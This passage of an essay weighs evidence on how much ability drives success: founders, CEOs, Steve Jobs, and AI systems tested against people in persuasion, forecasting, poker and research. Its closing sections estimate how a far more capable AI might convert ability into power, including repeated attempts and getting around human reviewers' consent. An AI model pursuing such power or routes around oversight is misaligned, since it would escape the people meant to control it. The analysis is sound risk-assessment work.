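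Founders who had succeeded before had a 30.3% chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with 21.8% for founders who had failed before and 20.9% for first-timers. These figures allow for differences in industry, year, location, stage of development and the investors' experience. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Lerner 2010), a summary from before publication, gave 20% for founders who had failed before and 18% for first-timers. In both sets of figures, a failed earlier company seems to have improved a founder's chances only a little.

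Most of the earlier winners did not win again. In the linear model, the gap of 8.5 percentage points between earlier winners and earlier failures implies a correlation of about 0.15 between the outcomes of a founder's two companies. The correlation between lasting traits and each outcome would then be √0.15, or about 0.39. Those traits include everything a founder carries from one company to the next, such as intelligence, contacts, energy, money and fame, so the correlation for intelligence alone should be no higher.

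However, this estimate may be too low because investors decided who got a second chance. The study's totals imply that roughly 12% of the founders who succeeded appear again with another venture-backed company, compared with 7% of those who failed. If investors backed only the more promising founders who had failed, the difference between the two groups would be smaller than it would be among all founders.

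Even two successes are weak evidence about one person. About 260 of the founders with a second company had succeeded with their first. At a 30.3% success rate, about 79 of them would succeed again. If they succeeded only as often as founders who had failed before, 57 still would. Someone collecting stories of founders who succeeded twice would therefore find plenty even if the first success predicted nothing.

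### Skill or reputation

A past winner may also do better the second time because other people expect them to. Engineers prefer to join companies they think will survive, and customers prefer to buy from them. A founder who was only lucky the first time would then have an advantage the second time, as in the urn where each red ball drawn makes another red ball more likely.

Gompers and colleagues looked for specific skills by dividing each founder's first result into timing and management. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. A founder who succeeded with a 1983 company therefore gets 0.52 for timing and the remaining 0.48 for management, while one who succeeded with a 1985 company gets 0.18 and 0.82. The full calculation also adjusts for features of the company.

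Timing and management both predicted later success. Founders at the 75th percentile for timing had a 30.5% chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with 23.7% at the 25th percentile. For management, the chances were 30.5% and 23.4%. The management score covers anything that made a company do better than others in its industry and year, including a better idea or luck.

Founders whose first company was well timed also tended to outperform others in the same industry and year with their second. But founders who outperformed their peers the first time did not choose better industries and years later. Gompers and colleagues infer that a well-timed success attracts better staff and customers, which makes the founder look like a better manager. The inference is plausible but indirect, since they had no data on who joined these companies or bought from them.

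They also argue that good timing is a skill, because founders who had it once tended to have it again. That evidence is less convincing. About 61% of second companies were in the same industry as the first, so a founder in an industry that stayed popular could have good timing twice without any skill at it. When the researchers adjusted for both industry and year, the link between a founder's first and second timing shrank to about an eighth of its original size, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. This is a severe test, though, because those two adjustments remove most of the differences in timing.

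The investors' experience provides another clue. The table gives the estimated chance of success for companies rather than individual founders.

| Founders' record | All companies | More experienced investors | Less experienced investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one earlier success | 30.7% | 32.2% | 31.6% |
| Earlier failure only | 21.3% | 25.9% | 17.7% |
| First company | 17.1% | 20.9% | 14.3% |

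Experienced investors made a large difference to everyone except past winners. Gompers and colleagues accept that this result fits two explanations. Past winners may be so capable that they don't need the help, or their reputation may already bring them what an experienced investor would have supplied. They found less support for the idea that past winners succeed because they are rich. Founders with their own money could wait before selling part of a company to investors, but past winners raised venture capital earlier than first-timers did.

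The pattern is steeper in newer data from *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026), which uses 4,500 founder profiles and counts 9% of them as successes. In the 3,600 profiles used to build its prediction model, the success rate was 8.5% for founders with no earlier exit (the sale or stock-market launch of a company), 22.8% for those with one and 60.0% for those with two. The paper calls earlier exits "near-deterministic", although more than three-quarters of founders with one exit failed. The 60% rate must also come from fewer than 40 founders, because a larger group would have raised the overall success rate above 9%. These are raw rates, so they combine the effects of skill, reputation, industry and everything else that past winners have.

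Another study, *What Matters Most?* (2025), combined results from research that uses AI to predict which start-ups will succeed, and ranked information about founders and teams relatively low. It attributes this to poor measurement, because researchers tend to use whatever is easy to find in a database, such as the number of founders or the rank of their university. The low rank is therefore weak evidence that founders don't matter. Most of these studies also cover a narrow group. *A Market for Lemons* (2017) notes that the evidence for persistence came from venture-backed firms and calls the wider findings on experienced founders contradictory, even though such founders start roughly a fifth of all new businesses.

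### The same songs in eight worlds

A founder's reputation carries over from the first company to the second, so the second is not an independent trial. An experiment with songs avoided this problem by running the same market several times in parallel.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment on a website, Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a site popular with teenagers. The experiment randomly assigned a fifth of them to see only the names of the bands and songs, and the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

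The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. The songs appeared in random order the first time, and with the most downloaded at the top the second time. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that saw no download counts, where people chose independently. Quality here means appeal to these listeners rather than the opinion of critics.

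In all eight worlds of both experiments, the hits took a larger share of downloads than they did when people chose independently. Which songs became hits also varied between worlds. Some variation would arise by chance in groups of 700, so Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent group into random halves of about that size and compared them. The same song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between these halves. Downloads were both more unequal and less predictable in the second experiment, where popularity was more visible.

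Watts later wrote in *The New York Times* that the song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th out of 48 for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five of a world, though that is about five times the chance it would have had if quality made no difference.

Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Downloads of the best songs also varied most between worlds, so quality predicted whether a song would avoid failure much better than how successful it would be. A later repetition gave similar results with 2,930 participants who differed considerably from the first groups in age, background and taste.

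The experiment shows that when buyers copy one another, a small early lead can produce a large and lasting difference in success between equally good products. Anyone who saw only one world would probably have found reasons why its top song deserved to win. A founder's technology company can benefit from an early lead in the same way, since early customers attract other customers and investors follow other investors.

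But a founder, unlike a song, can respond to failure by changing the product, looking for different customers or starting again. Buyers also have more reason to check the quality of a computer than of a free song. On the other hand, Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real cultural markets, where advertising and the media add to it, so their experiment may understate how unpredictable success is.

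The songs also covered a limited range of quality. The researchers drew them from about 1,000 bands that paid roughly $10 a month for extra features on a music website, and left out bands that had toured widely or attracted many visitors. There was no song that nearly every listener would have preferred to the other 47. The results therefore provide little evidence about a competitor who is far better than all the others, which is the kind the argument from exceptional people is about.

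### How much chief executives matter

Most large companies have several chief executives in succession, and each usually serves for several years. Researchers can therefore measure how much of the variation in company performance coincides with changes of chief executive, after accounting for the year, the industry and the company. They call this share the CEO effect, and most estimates are around 15%.

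Fitza (2014) argued in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* that much of the measured CEO effect could be chance. He measured performance by return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of everything the company owns, and found a CEO effect of 17.7% of the variation in performance. When he replaced the real returns with random numbers, he still got an average of 13.3%. He calculated that a CEO effect of only 3.9 to 5.0% could be clearly distinguished from chance.

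Random numbers produce an apparent effect because chief executives serve too few years for luck to average out. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the calculation with 20,348 yearly results from 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies. Giving each chief executive an average, in addition to the company's own, adds 2,228 quantities to fit. With pure noise, these should account for about 11% of the variation (2,228 ÷ 20,348), and Quigley and Graffin found 11.0%.

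They replied that standard statistical corrections remove this problem. When they corrected for the number of quantities fitted, the CEO effect was zero in the random data and 13.0% in the real data. They preferred a multilevel model, which estimates how much CEOs vary overall instead of fitting a separate average for each one. It gave 0.1% for the random data and 21.8% for the real data.

This is a good answer to the claim that year-to-year noise produces the whole effect. It doesn't address luck that lasts for most of a chief executive's tenure, such as a predecessor's successful product. Quigley and Graffin acknowledge this, but expect such events to cancel out because luck makes good leaders look worse as often as it makes poor leaders look better. That argument is wrong because the CEO effect measures spread. Luck that is unrelated to skill makes chief executives' results vary more than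 they would from skill alone, so it inflates the effect.

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, responded that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck, regardless of method. The dispute depends largely on how long luck lasts. If a lucky product raises profits for four years, the result looks much like four years of good management. FORRT's *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2022 study that again found a high CEO effect in a much larger sample, but a larger sample doesn't separate lasting luck from good management.

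Shareholders would care about even the low estimate of the CEO effect. In Quigley and Graffin's data, the average return on assets was about 4.6%. A CEO effect of 21.8% means that a chief executive who is one standard deviation better raises that return by about 3.7 percentage points. With an effect of 3.9%, the gain would be about 1.6 points.

*CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025) uses records of all Hungarian firms from 1992 to 2022. It compares real changes of chief executive with fake ones, which the researchers assigned at random to firms that kept the same leader. A fake change can't affect a firm, so any apparent effect is noise that the researchers can subtract. A chief executive who was better than the previous one raised performance by 3%, and a worse one lowered it by 2%. These modest figures cover only operational decisions, because the study treats strategy as the owners' responsibility.

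None of these studies measured intelligence. A large CEO effect could come from experience, character or a lucky choice of strategy. In the Swedish data, CEOs' test scores predicted very little about how their companies did.

### Steve Jobs and his companies

Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, is famous because he succeeded, but he led several companies, so his career includes some repeated trials. The only evidence of his ability from before that success is an anecdote he told his biographer Walter Isaacson, that a test near the end of fourth grade put him at the level of a second-year high-school student. If that placed him in the top 1%, about 40,000 Americans born in the same year were as able.

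Jobs founded Apple in 1976, when he was 21, with the engineer Steve Wozniak. Wozniak designed its first computers, and Jobs saw that they could sell them. The timing was excellent, since cheap microprocessors had just made personal computers possible and no large company dominated the market. Mike Markkula, a former Intel manager, provided about $250,000 in early investment and loans and helped them plan the business. Apple went public in 1980. Its success can't show how much Jobs contributed, because he, Wozniak, Markkula and the timing were all part of the same trial.

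After losing a power struggle at Apple, Jobs founded another computer company, NeXT, in 1985. He now had experience, money and fame, and he raised $20 million from the businessman Ross Perot and $100 million from Canon. But only 18% of the venture-backed computer companies founded that year went public, and NeXT was not one of them. It sold about 50,000 computers and stopped making them in 1993. Apple bought it in 1997 for about $400 million, which would count as a success under a looser definition that Gompers and colleagues also tried. Jobs's reputation and generous backing weren't enough to take NeXT public, but that is weak evidence against his skill. If skill had raised his chance of going public from 18% to 27%, he would still have had a 73% chance of failing.

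In 1986 Jobs bought the computer graphics group that became Pixar, and he spent about $50 million on it before it succeeded. Pixar went public in 1995, a week after releasing *Toy Story*. Ed Catmull and John Lasseter, who led the technical and creative work, had joined the group before Jobs bought it. Jobs mainly contributed persistence and money, and the money came from Apple. His first success, whatever caused it, therefore helped pay for his second.

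The best evidence for Jobs's skill comes from his return to Apple in 1997. Three other chief executives had led the company since he left, and it lost about $1 billion that year. It made a profit the following year, introduced the iPod in 2001 and the iPhone in 2007, and became the world's most valuable company in 2011. Companies often replace their leaders at a low point, so we would expect some recovery from regression to the mean, but hardly one this large. Jobs also had NeXT's software, talented designers already at Apple, and more authority than most chief executives. But his predecessors had the same brand and many of the same staff, and they did much worse.

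Apple's later growth makes it harder to credit the company's value to one person. Apple was worth about $350 billion when Jobs died in 2011, and it passed $3 trillion under his successor, Tim Cook. Jobs had chosen Cook and built much of the organisation that Cook took over, but most of the increase came from what other people did with that organisation.

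## Direct tests of AI systems against people

Researchers can give an AI system the same kind of task thousands of times, whereas nobody can rerun Apple's recovery with someone other than Jobs in charge. Researchers also choose the system before they know how it will do, so they count its failures as well as its successes, and they can give people the same task for comparison. They don't have to judge the system's ability from its later fame, as biographers do with generals.

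### The selection that remains

Developers can still publish only their best results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that AI-written papers cost little to produce. A developer can submit many of them to conferences and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, twenty submissions give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

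The choice of tasks may also make AI systems look better at research than they are. In most tests of AI research, a system has to improve a single number, such as the speed of training a model, because a computer can score the result. Research also involves choosing a question and recognising that an approach has failed, which a computer can't easily score.

Researchers also tend to test models that have already done well. If a team picks a model for its results in one experiment and then tests it in a new one, the luck of the first experiment doesn't carry over, so the new result is still a fair measure of that model. It is weak evidence of how a typical AI system would do.

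### Persuading strangers

The most direct comparison with gifted orators comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June and since revised. They ran four preregistered experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people recruited online rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

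The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten policy positions themselves, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best of them could win £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The table gives the average change in agreement, compared with the control group.

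| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in an earlier tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The tournament began with 1,154 members of the public, so its best performers were selected for their success. They did better than random people in the new experiment, which suggests that persuasion is partly a lasting skill, but they also had more practice and could earn more.

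Next, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. In comparisons of conversations within the same study, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points before the coaching to 4.1 after. The debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

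The AI's lead came mainly from how much it could write. Debaters typically took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. An AI of this kind is therefore not much like a great orator, who has to persuade people at human speed.

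The experiment also shows that describing an AI's advantage in SDs can make its effect sound larger than it is. After allowing for chance, Hackenburg and colleagues put the SD of persuasiveness among people in the same group at about 0.7 points. On that scale the AI was at least six SDs better than the average elite debater, and no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points out of 100, and 48% of the people who began as opponents ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups. The lead in SDs is so large mainly because human persuaders differ so little from one another.

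### Donations and lasting effects

People can change their opinions without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from the same firm, which had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence. This comparison used only the model that had performed best in the earlier experiments, with a strategy that had worked in previous research.

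Both advantages had largely faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their opinions five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which left the AI ahead by 1.5 points. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the researchers did not test this.

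The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. Friends, doctors and politicians can meet people face to face, and they have relationships and reputations that the canvassers lacked. So the study is strong evidence about text conversations between strangers, but much weaker evidence about leading a party.

An older language model, Llama 3.1, did less well on a different measure. In *This House Debates AI*, it took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters, and independent raters chose the winners. It won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 debaters by average score. The two studies can't show how much AI persuasion has improved, because winning a debate is not the same as changing someone's mind.

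### Forecasting tournaments

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a website where people estimate the chances of future events, and hundreds of entrants answered questions on topics such as the price of oil and restrictions on data centres. According to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in Hindustan Times, AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The newspaper does not give the points, so the margin of victory is unclear. One man, Jeffrey Liang, built the winning program in less than 150 hours, and it beat the entries of four start-ups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million.

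Three places in the top five are better evidence than the win alone, which may owe more to luck. The strength of the human field also matters, and the best forecasters in the world don't necessarily enter. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own programs ranked 33rd out of 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup. That put it in the top 3% overall, but below the middle of the 54 who had forecast on most of the questions, among whom it also ranked 33rd. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, calls such wins "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

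Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a stricter test, run between January and April 2026, which compared AI programs with the best human forecasters the company could find. Ten professionals and the programs answered the same 99 questions, and neither side saw the other's forecasts. Metaculus chose the programs for the AI team by their scores on separate questions, so a program could not get onto the team through lucky answers to the 99. It then combined each side's forecasts and compared their accuracy, with a score of zero meaning a tie.

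The AI team scored −1.25, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. This narrow loss could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but when the AI team was more accurate, its margin was often larger. Individually, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every program.

The AI programs' narrow loss in spring and victory in September are compatible. The programs may have improved in between, and the professionals were probably a stronger field than the Cup's entrants. Together the results suggest that the best AI forecasters were about as good as the best people in 2026, but neither result shows an AI that was much better.

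### Small edges over many rounds

A gap of 1.25 is too small to detect with 99 questions. If the scores kept varying as much as they did in the spring, detecting a true gap of that size would take about 830 questions. The same problem arises in poker, where luck decides most hands and skill shows only over thousands of them.

In 2019 the poker program Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, played 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit hold'em against leading professionals. It won an average of about 0.048 big blinds per hand, a big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A player's result on a single hand has an SD of roughly 10 big blinds, about 200 times as large. For a player with this advantage, the expected lead after n hands, measured in SDs of luck, is

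lead = (0.048 × n) ÷ (10 × √n) = 0.0048 × √n

Luck grows only with the square root of the number of hands, while the gain from skill grows in direct proportion to it.

| Hands played | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.999% |

By this calculation, even 10,000 hands would have left considerable doubt. The researchers therefore used a statistical method that removed part of the luck of the cards, but their estimate was still uncertain by about half its size.

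Skill has almost no effect on who wins a single hand of poker, but it determines who wins over a million hands. Similarly, an AI system with a slight advantage could gain a great deal if it could act many thousands of times. To benefit from a slight advantage, though, a poker player must be able to survive a bad run and find opponents willing to keep playing.

Forecasters can also turn small advantages into money by betting repeatedly. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, a start-up whose AI came fifth in the September Cup, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi. A founder of Preseen, a rival start-up whose AI missed the top five, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Ranking the two AIs by these profits would reverse their order in the Cup. The Preseen founder's return was also the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, which makes it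 an extreme example of selection on outcomes. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander relays another founder's claim to have beaten the stock market by 25%, but allows that this could be luck.

### From code to software that people use

Most work, unlike poker, passes through other people before it produces a result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of an AI's help remains after that process by following more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study compares people who use AI with people who don't, so it tests what extra ability adds to human work, not whether an AI can replace a programmer.

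The researchers compared the output of each developer who adopted an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The figures below are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that carry out a whole task alone.

| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17-fold |
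| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by "weak links". People still have to review the code, agree on changes and prepare a release, and AI had done much less to speed up those steps. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. At 0, every unit of output needs fixed amounts of both inputs. At 1 the inputs multiply, as in Shockley's model of scientific output. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for AI-generated work and human effort. For a single stage where the two count equally, an assumption that keeps the example simple, this gives

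output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. In this model, a far more capable programmer hardly helps unless the human stage also changes.

The number of new apps rose after mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. A growing share of apps did not attract even a modest audience. These apps may have been poor, or users may not have discovered them yet. Users' time is also limited, so apps compete for it somewhat as Swedish politicians compete for seats.

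The researchers could not assign the tools at random, and a developer may adopt one just as a busy project begins. To address this, they matched developers on the previous 12 weeks of activity and checked that tools without AI did not produce the same pattern. The size of the increase in coding remains in doubt, since they also cite a randomised trial in which AI agents slowed experienced developers by 19%. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the bottlenecks may differ.

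### Research papers that failed review

In software, people were the limiting factor, but Kirgis and colleagues found a case in which the AI was. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that a language model adopts, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model and access to powerful computers. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

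The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, except that the researchers had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

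The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. An AI reviewer, which the agents could consult as often as they liked, rejected every draft and raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. The result fits Shockley's multiplication of factors, because the agents' excellent engineering did little to make up for their poor choice of evidence.

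Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, and saw similar failures. The study also had no comparison group of other researchers answering the same questions in six days. The original authors had spent months on those questions, so the study can't show that people would have done better in the same time.

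A superintelligent system would by definition have better research judgement than these agents, so poor judgement would no longer be a bottleneck. Greater intelligence would not by itself remove the other kind of weak link, such as the need for a reviewer to approve the code or for a customer to want another app. A system might replace the reviewer or persuade the customer, but its success would then depend on getting other people's consent or finding a way around it.

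### From skill to power

The poker, coding and research results measure skill or output in settings that other people control. The persuasion study comes closer to testing power, since politicians, founders and conquerors all needed other people's support. But unlike a conqueror, the AI could not use what it won to gain more. The donations went to Save the Children, and the debaters had chosen the policies it argued for.

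An AI system would also have to reach people before it could persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms control access to their users, and that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A system that can hold thousands of conversations at once has an advantage, but so does a campaign or company that already has a large audience. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore suggest that influence could go to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for.

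Forecasts give power only to people who can act on them. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the start-up Mantic has worked for the British government, and hedge funds have been among the quickest to buy AI forecasts. These customers already have money or authority, and better forecasts could help them use it well.

Deciding what to do also requires conditional forecasts, unlike most of those in the tournaments. Before invading Russia, for example, Napoleon needed to know what would happen if he invaded and if he didn't. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind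 the best human forecasters on these questions.

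## What a corrected inference says about superintelligent AI

Even the best AI systems in these tests beat people at some tasks and lose to them at others, so none is superintelligent. To estimate what a superintelligence could do, we still have to extrapolate a relationship measured among people far beyond the human range. The argument from exceptional people takes the slope of that relationship from famous winners. Correcting the slope for selection gives much smaller estimates, though some are still large enough to worry about.

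### A system 10 SD above average

Suppose a system is 10 SD above the human average in ability, and ability correlates with outcomes at 0.3, as in the linear model. Its expected outcome is then 0.3 × 10 = 3 SD above average. About 1 person in 740, or roughly 11 million people alive today, does at least that well. The biographer who credited a conqueror's whole career to his ability would have used a slope of 3.3 and predicted an outcome 33 SD above average for the same system.

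The system could also do much better than its expected outcome. A one-in-a-million outcome is 4.75 SD above average, so the system needs another 1.75 SD from luck and other factors, which have a combined SD of 0.95. The chance of that is about 3%, compared with about 1 in 3 million for an average person, so the system is about 100,000 times as likely to reach that outcome. If it could make 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 97%.

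These results depend heavily on the correlation. The rough estimates from the cohort studies ranged from about 0.2 for members of parliament to about 0.45 for academic success.

| Correlation | Expected outcome | Chance of a one-in-a-million outcome | Chance of at least one in 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 SD | 1 in 12,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 2 SD | 1 in 400 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 3 SD | 3.3% | 97% |
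| 0.45 | 4.5 SD | 39% | almost 100% |

A one-in-a-million outcome is also far short of controlling the world, since about 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive have achieved one. The most successful person alive would be about 6.3 SD above average. With a correlation of 0.3, the system would have about 1 chance in 4,000 of matching that person in a single attempt, and about a 2% chance in 100 independent attempts.

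The attempts may not be independent, because a hundred copies of one system have the same training and blind spots and may face the same defences. If half of the variation in "everything else" comes from causes that affect all the copies alike, the chance that 100 attempts produce a one-in-a-million outcome falls from 97% to 46%. If nine-tenths does, the chance is 14%, and if all of it does, 100 attempts are no more likely to produce one than a single attempt. Defenders who learn from the first attempt would lower the chance further.

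### Why a weak link can become a strong one

A correlation depends on how much ability varies, as well as on the slope. Suppose that ability varied three times as much as it does among people, while the slope and everything else stayed the same. Differences in ability would then produce an SD of 0.9 in outcomes instead of 0.3, and the correlation would be

0.9 ÷ √(0.9² + 0.95²) = 0.69

Widening the range of ability strengthens its correlation with power, the reverse of range restriction. If ability varied ten times as much, the correlation would be 0.95. Ability could therefore be a poor predictor of power among people but a very good one in a population that also included far more capable machines.

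Comparing two individuals gives the same result. If ability and outcomes correlate at 0.3, a person 2 SD above average in ability gets a better outcome than an average person about 67% of the time, and a system 10 SD above average would do so about 99% of the time.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) raises a common objection, among many others, to the argument that AI could destroy humanity. Grace points out that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, that elected representatives are only slightly cleverer than their voters, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. These facts do count against a steep slope among people. But they all concern gaps of about 2 SD, and even a shallow slope produces a large difference over a gap five times as wide.

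Grace expects the reply that people are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much, and she answers it with chess. The best and worst human players differ by about 2,000 points on the Elo scale, the usual rating system. Rough guesses she found online put an amateur between 400 and 2,800 points above a program that moves at random. The human range in chess is therefore wide, which makes 10 standard deviations a very long way for a machine to go. That is a reason to doubt that AI systems will soon be so far ahead, but it doesn't show that they would gain little if they were.

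She also observes that elephants do not rule gnats, despite being far more intelligent. But elephants would gain little from ruling gnats. Humans have exterminated or confined many of the large animals that competed with them, which is a closer comparison to what worries people about AI.

### What 10 SD would mean

The calculation treats 10 SD as a definite amount of ability, but IQ tests can't measure amounts of ability because they only rank people. On a bell curve, about 1 person in 10²³ would be 10 SD above average. Only about 100 billion people (10¹¹) have ever lived, so nobody could calibrate a test at that level. Going from 100 to 115 also need not involve the same gain in reasoning as going from 130 to 145, and no one can say what the step from 235 to 250 would involve.

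"10 SD above average" could therefore describe a system that reasons like a very clever person but much faster, or one that has ideas no person could follow. It could also describe a modest advantage on a scale where people hardly differ, such as the AI's lead in persuasiveness over elite debaters.

The slope may also change outside the human range. The study of European monarchs found clear effects only among the more inbred rulers, which would fit a slope that flattens as ability rises. The studies of gifted children and top earners found no such flattening. But data on humans can't show whether the slope steepens or flattens beyond that range, so any argument for either has to rest on how particular kinds of work and competition operate.

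### Small advantages in competition

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that small advantages can bring disproportionate rewards. He is answering the view that greater intelligence will achieve little because many important problems become enormously harder as they grow. The standard example is finding the shortest route through a set of cities. On this view, a much better planner can handle only a few more cities, earns only slightly more by doing so, and changes little in the long run.

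Gwern rejects nearly every step of this argument. The proofs that problems are hard mostly concern perfect answers to the worst cases, which people seldom need. By 2007 programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible one. He also argues that a slightly better answer can earn a much larger reward. A racehorse that wins by a fraction of a second still takes the prize. A haulage company may keep only a few per cent of its revenue as profit, so removing the last 1 or 2% of waste from its routes would give it a major advantage.

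Chess gives his clearest example, because ratings predict results by a formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player in history, reached a peak rating of 2882. Komodo, a leading program in 2016, had a rating of 3358. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected 94% of the points in a game between them. If we ignore draws and treat this as Komodo's chance of winning, Carlsen would win about 1 in 17 single games and about 1 in 500 five-game matches.

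By the same formula, a program rated 1,000 points above its opponent can expect to score 99.7%, so another 1,000 rating points would gain it almost nothing against that opponent. Small advantages bring the largest returns when rivals are closely matched. Chess players also start every game with the same pieces, whereas an AI system without money or legal rights would start far behind a government. Komodo's rating doesn't measure how large a handicap the program could overcome.

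Gwern adds that luck cancels over a lifetime of decisions while the benefits of intelligence accumulate, as the benefits of skill do over many hands of poker. In the linear model, if luck is independent from one decision to the next, a correlation of 0.03 between ability and the result of each decision becomes a correlation of 0.69 between ability and the total result of 1,000 decisions. Careers include thousands of decisions, but the correlations in the Swedish studies were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, so either luck cancels less than the model assumes or a few events outweigh the rest. The slopes from those studies already include whatever advantage had built up by the time the researchers measured success, so adding Gwern's effect to them would count it twice. An AI system that made far more decisions than a person does in a lifetime could still gain more from this accumulation.

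He also argues that even if returns diminish, a large enough increase in inputs can still produce large gains. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't 11 times as good at anything obvious. Humans have 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, humans have remade the planet. Shared knowledge also contributed to the human advantage.

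### Room for improvement

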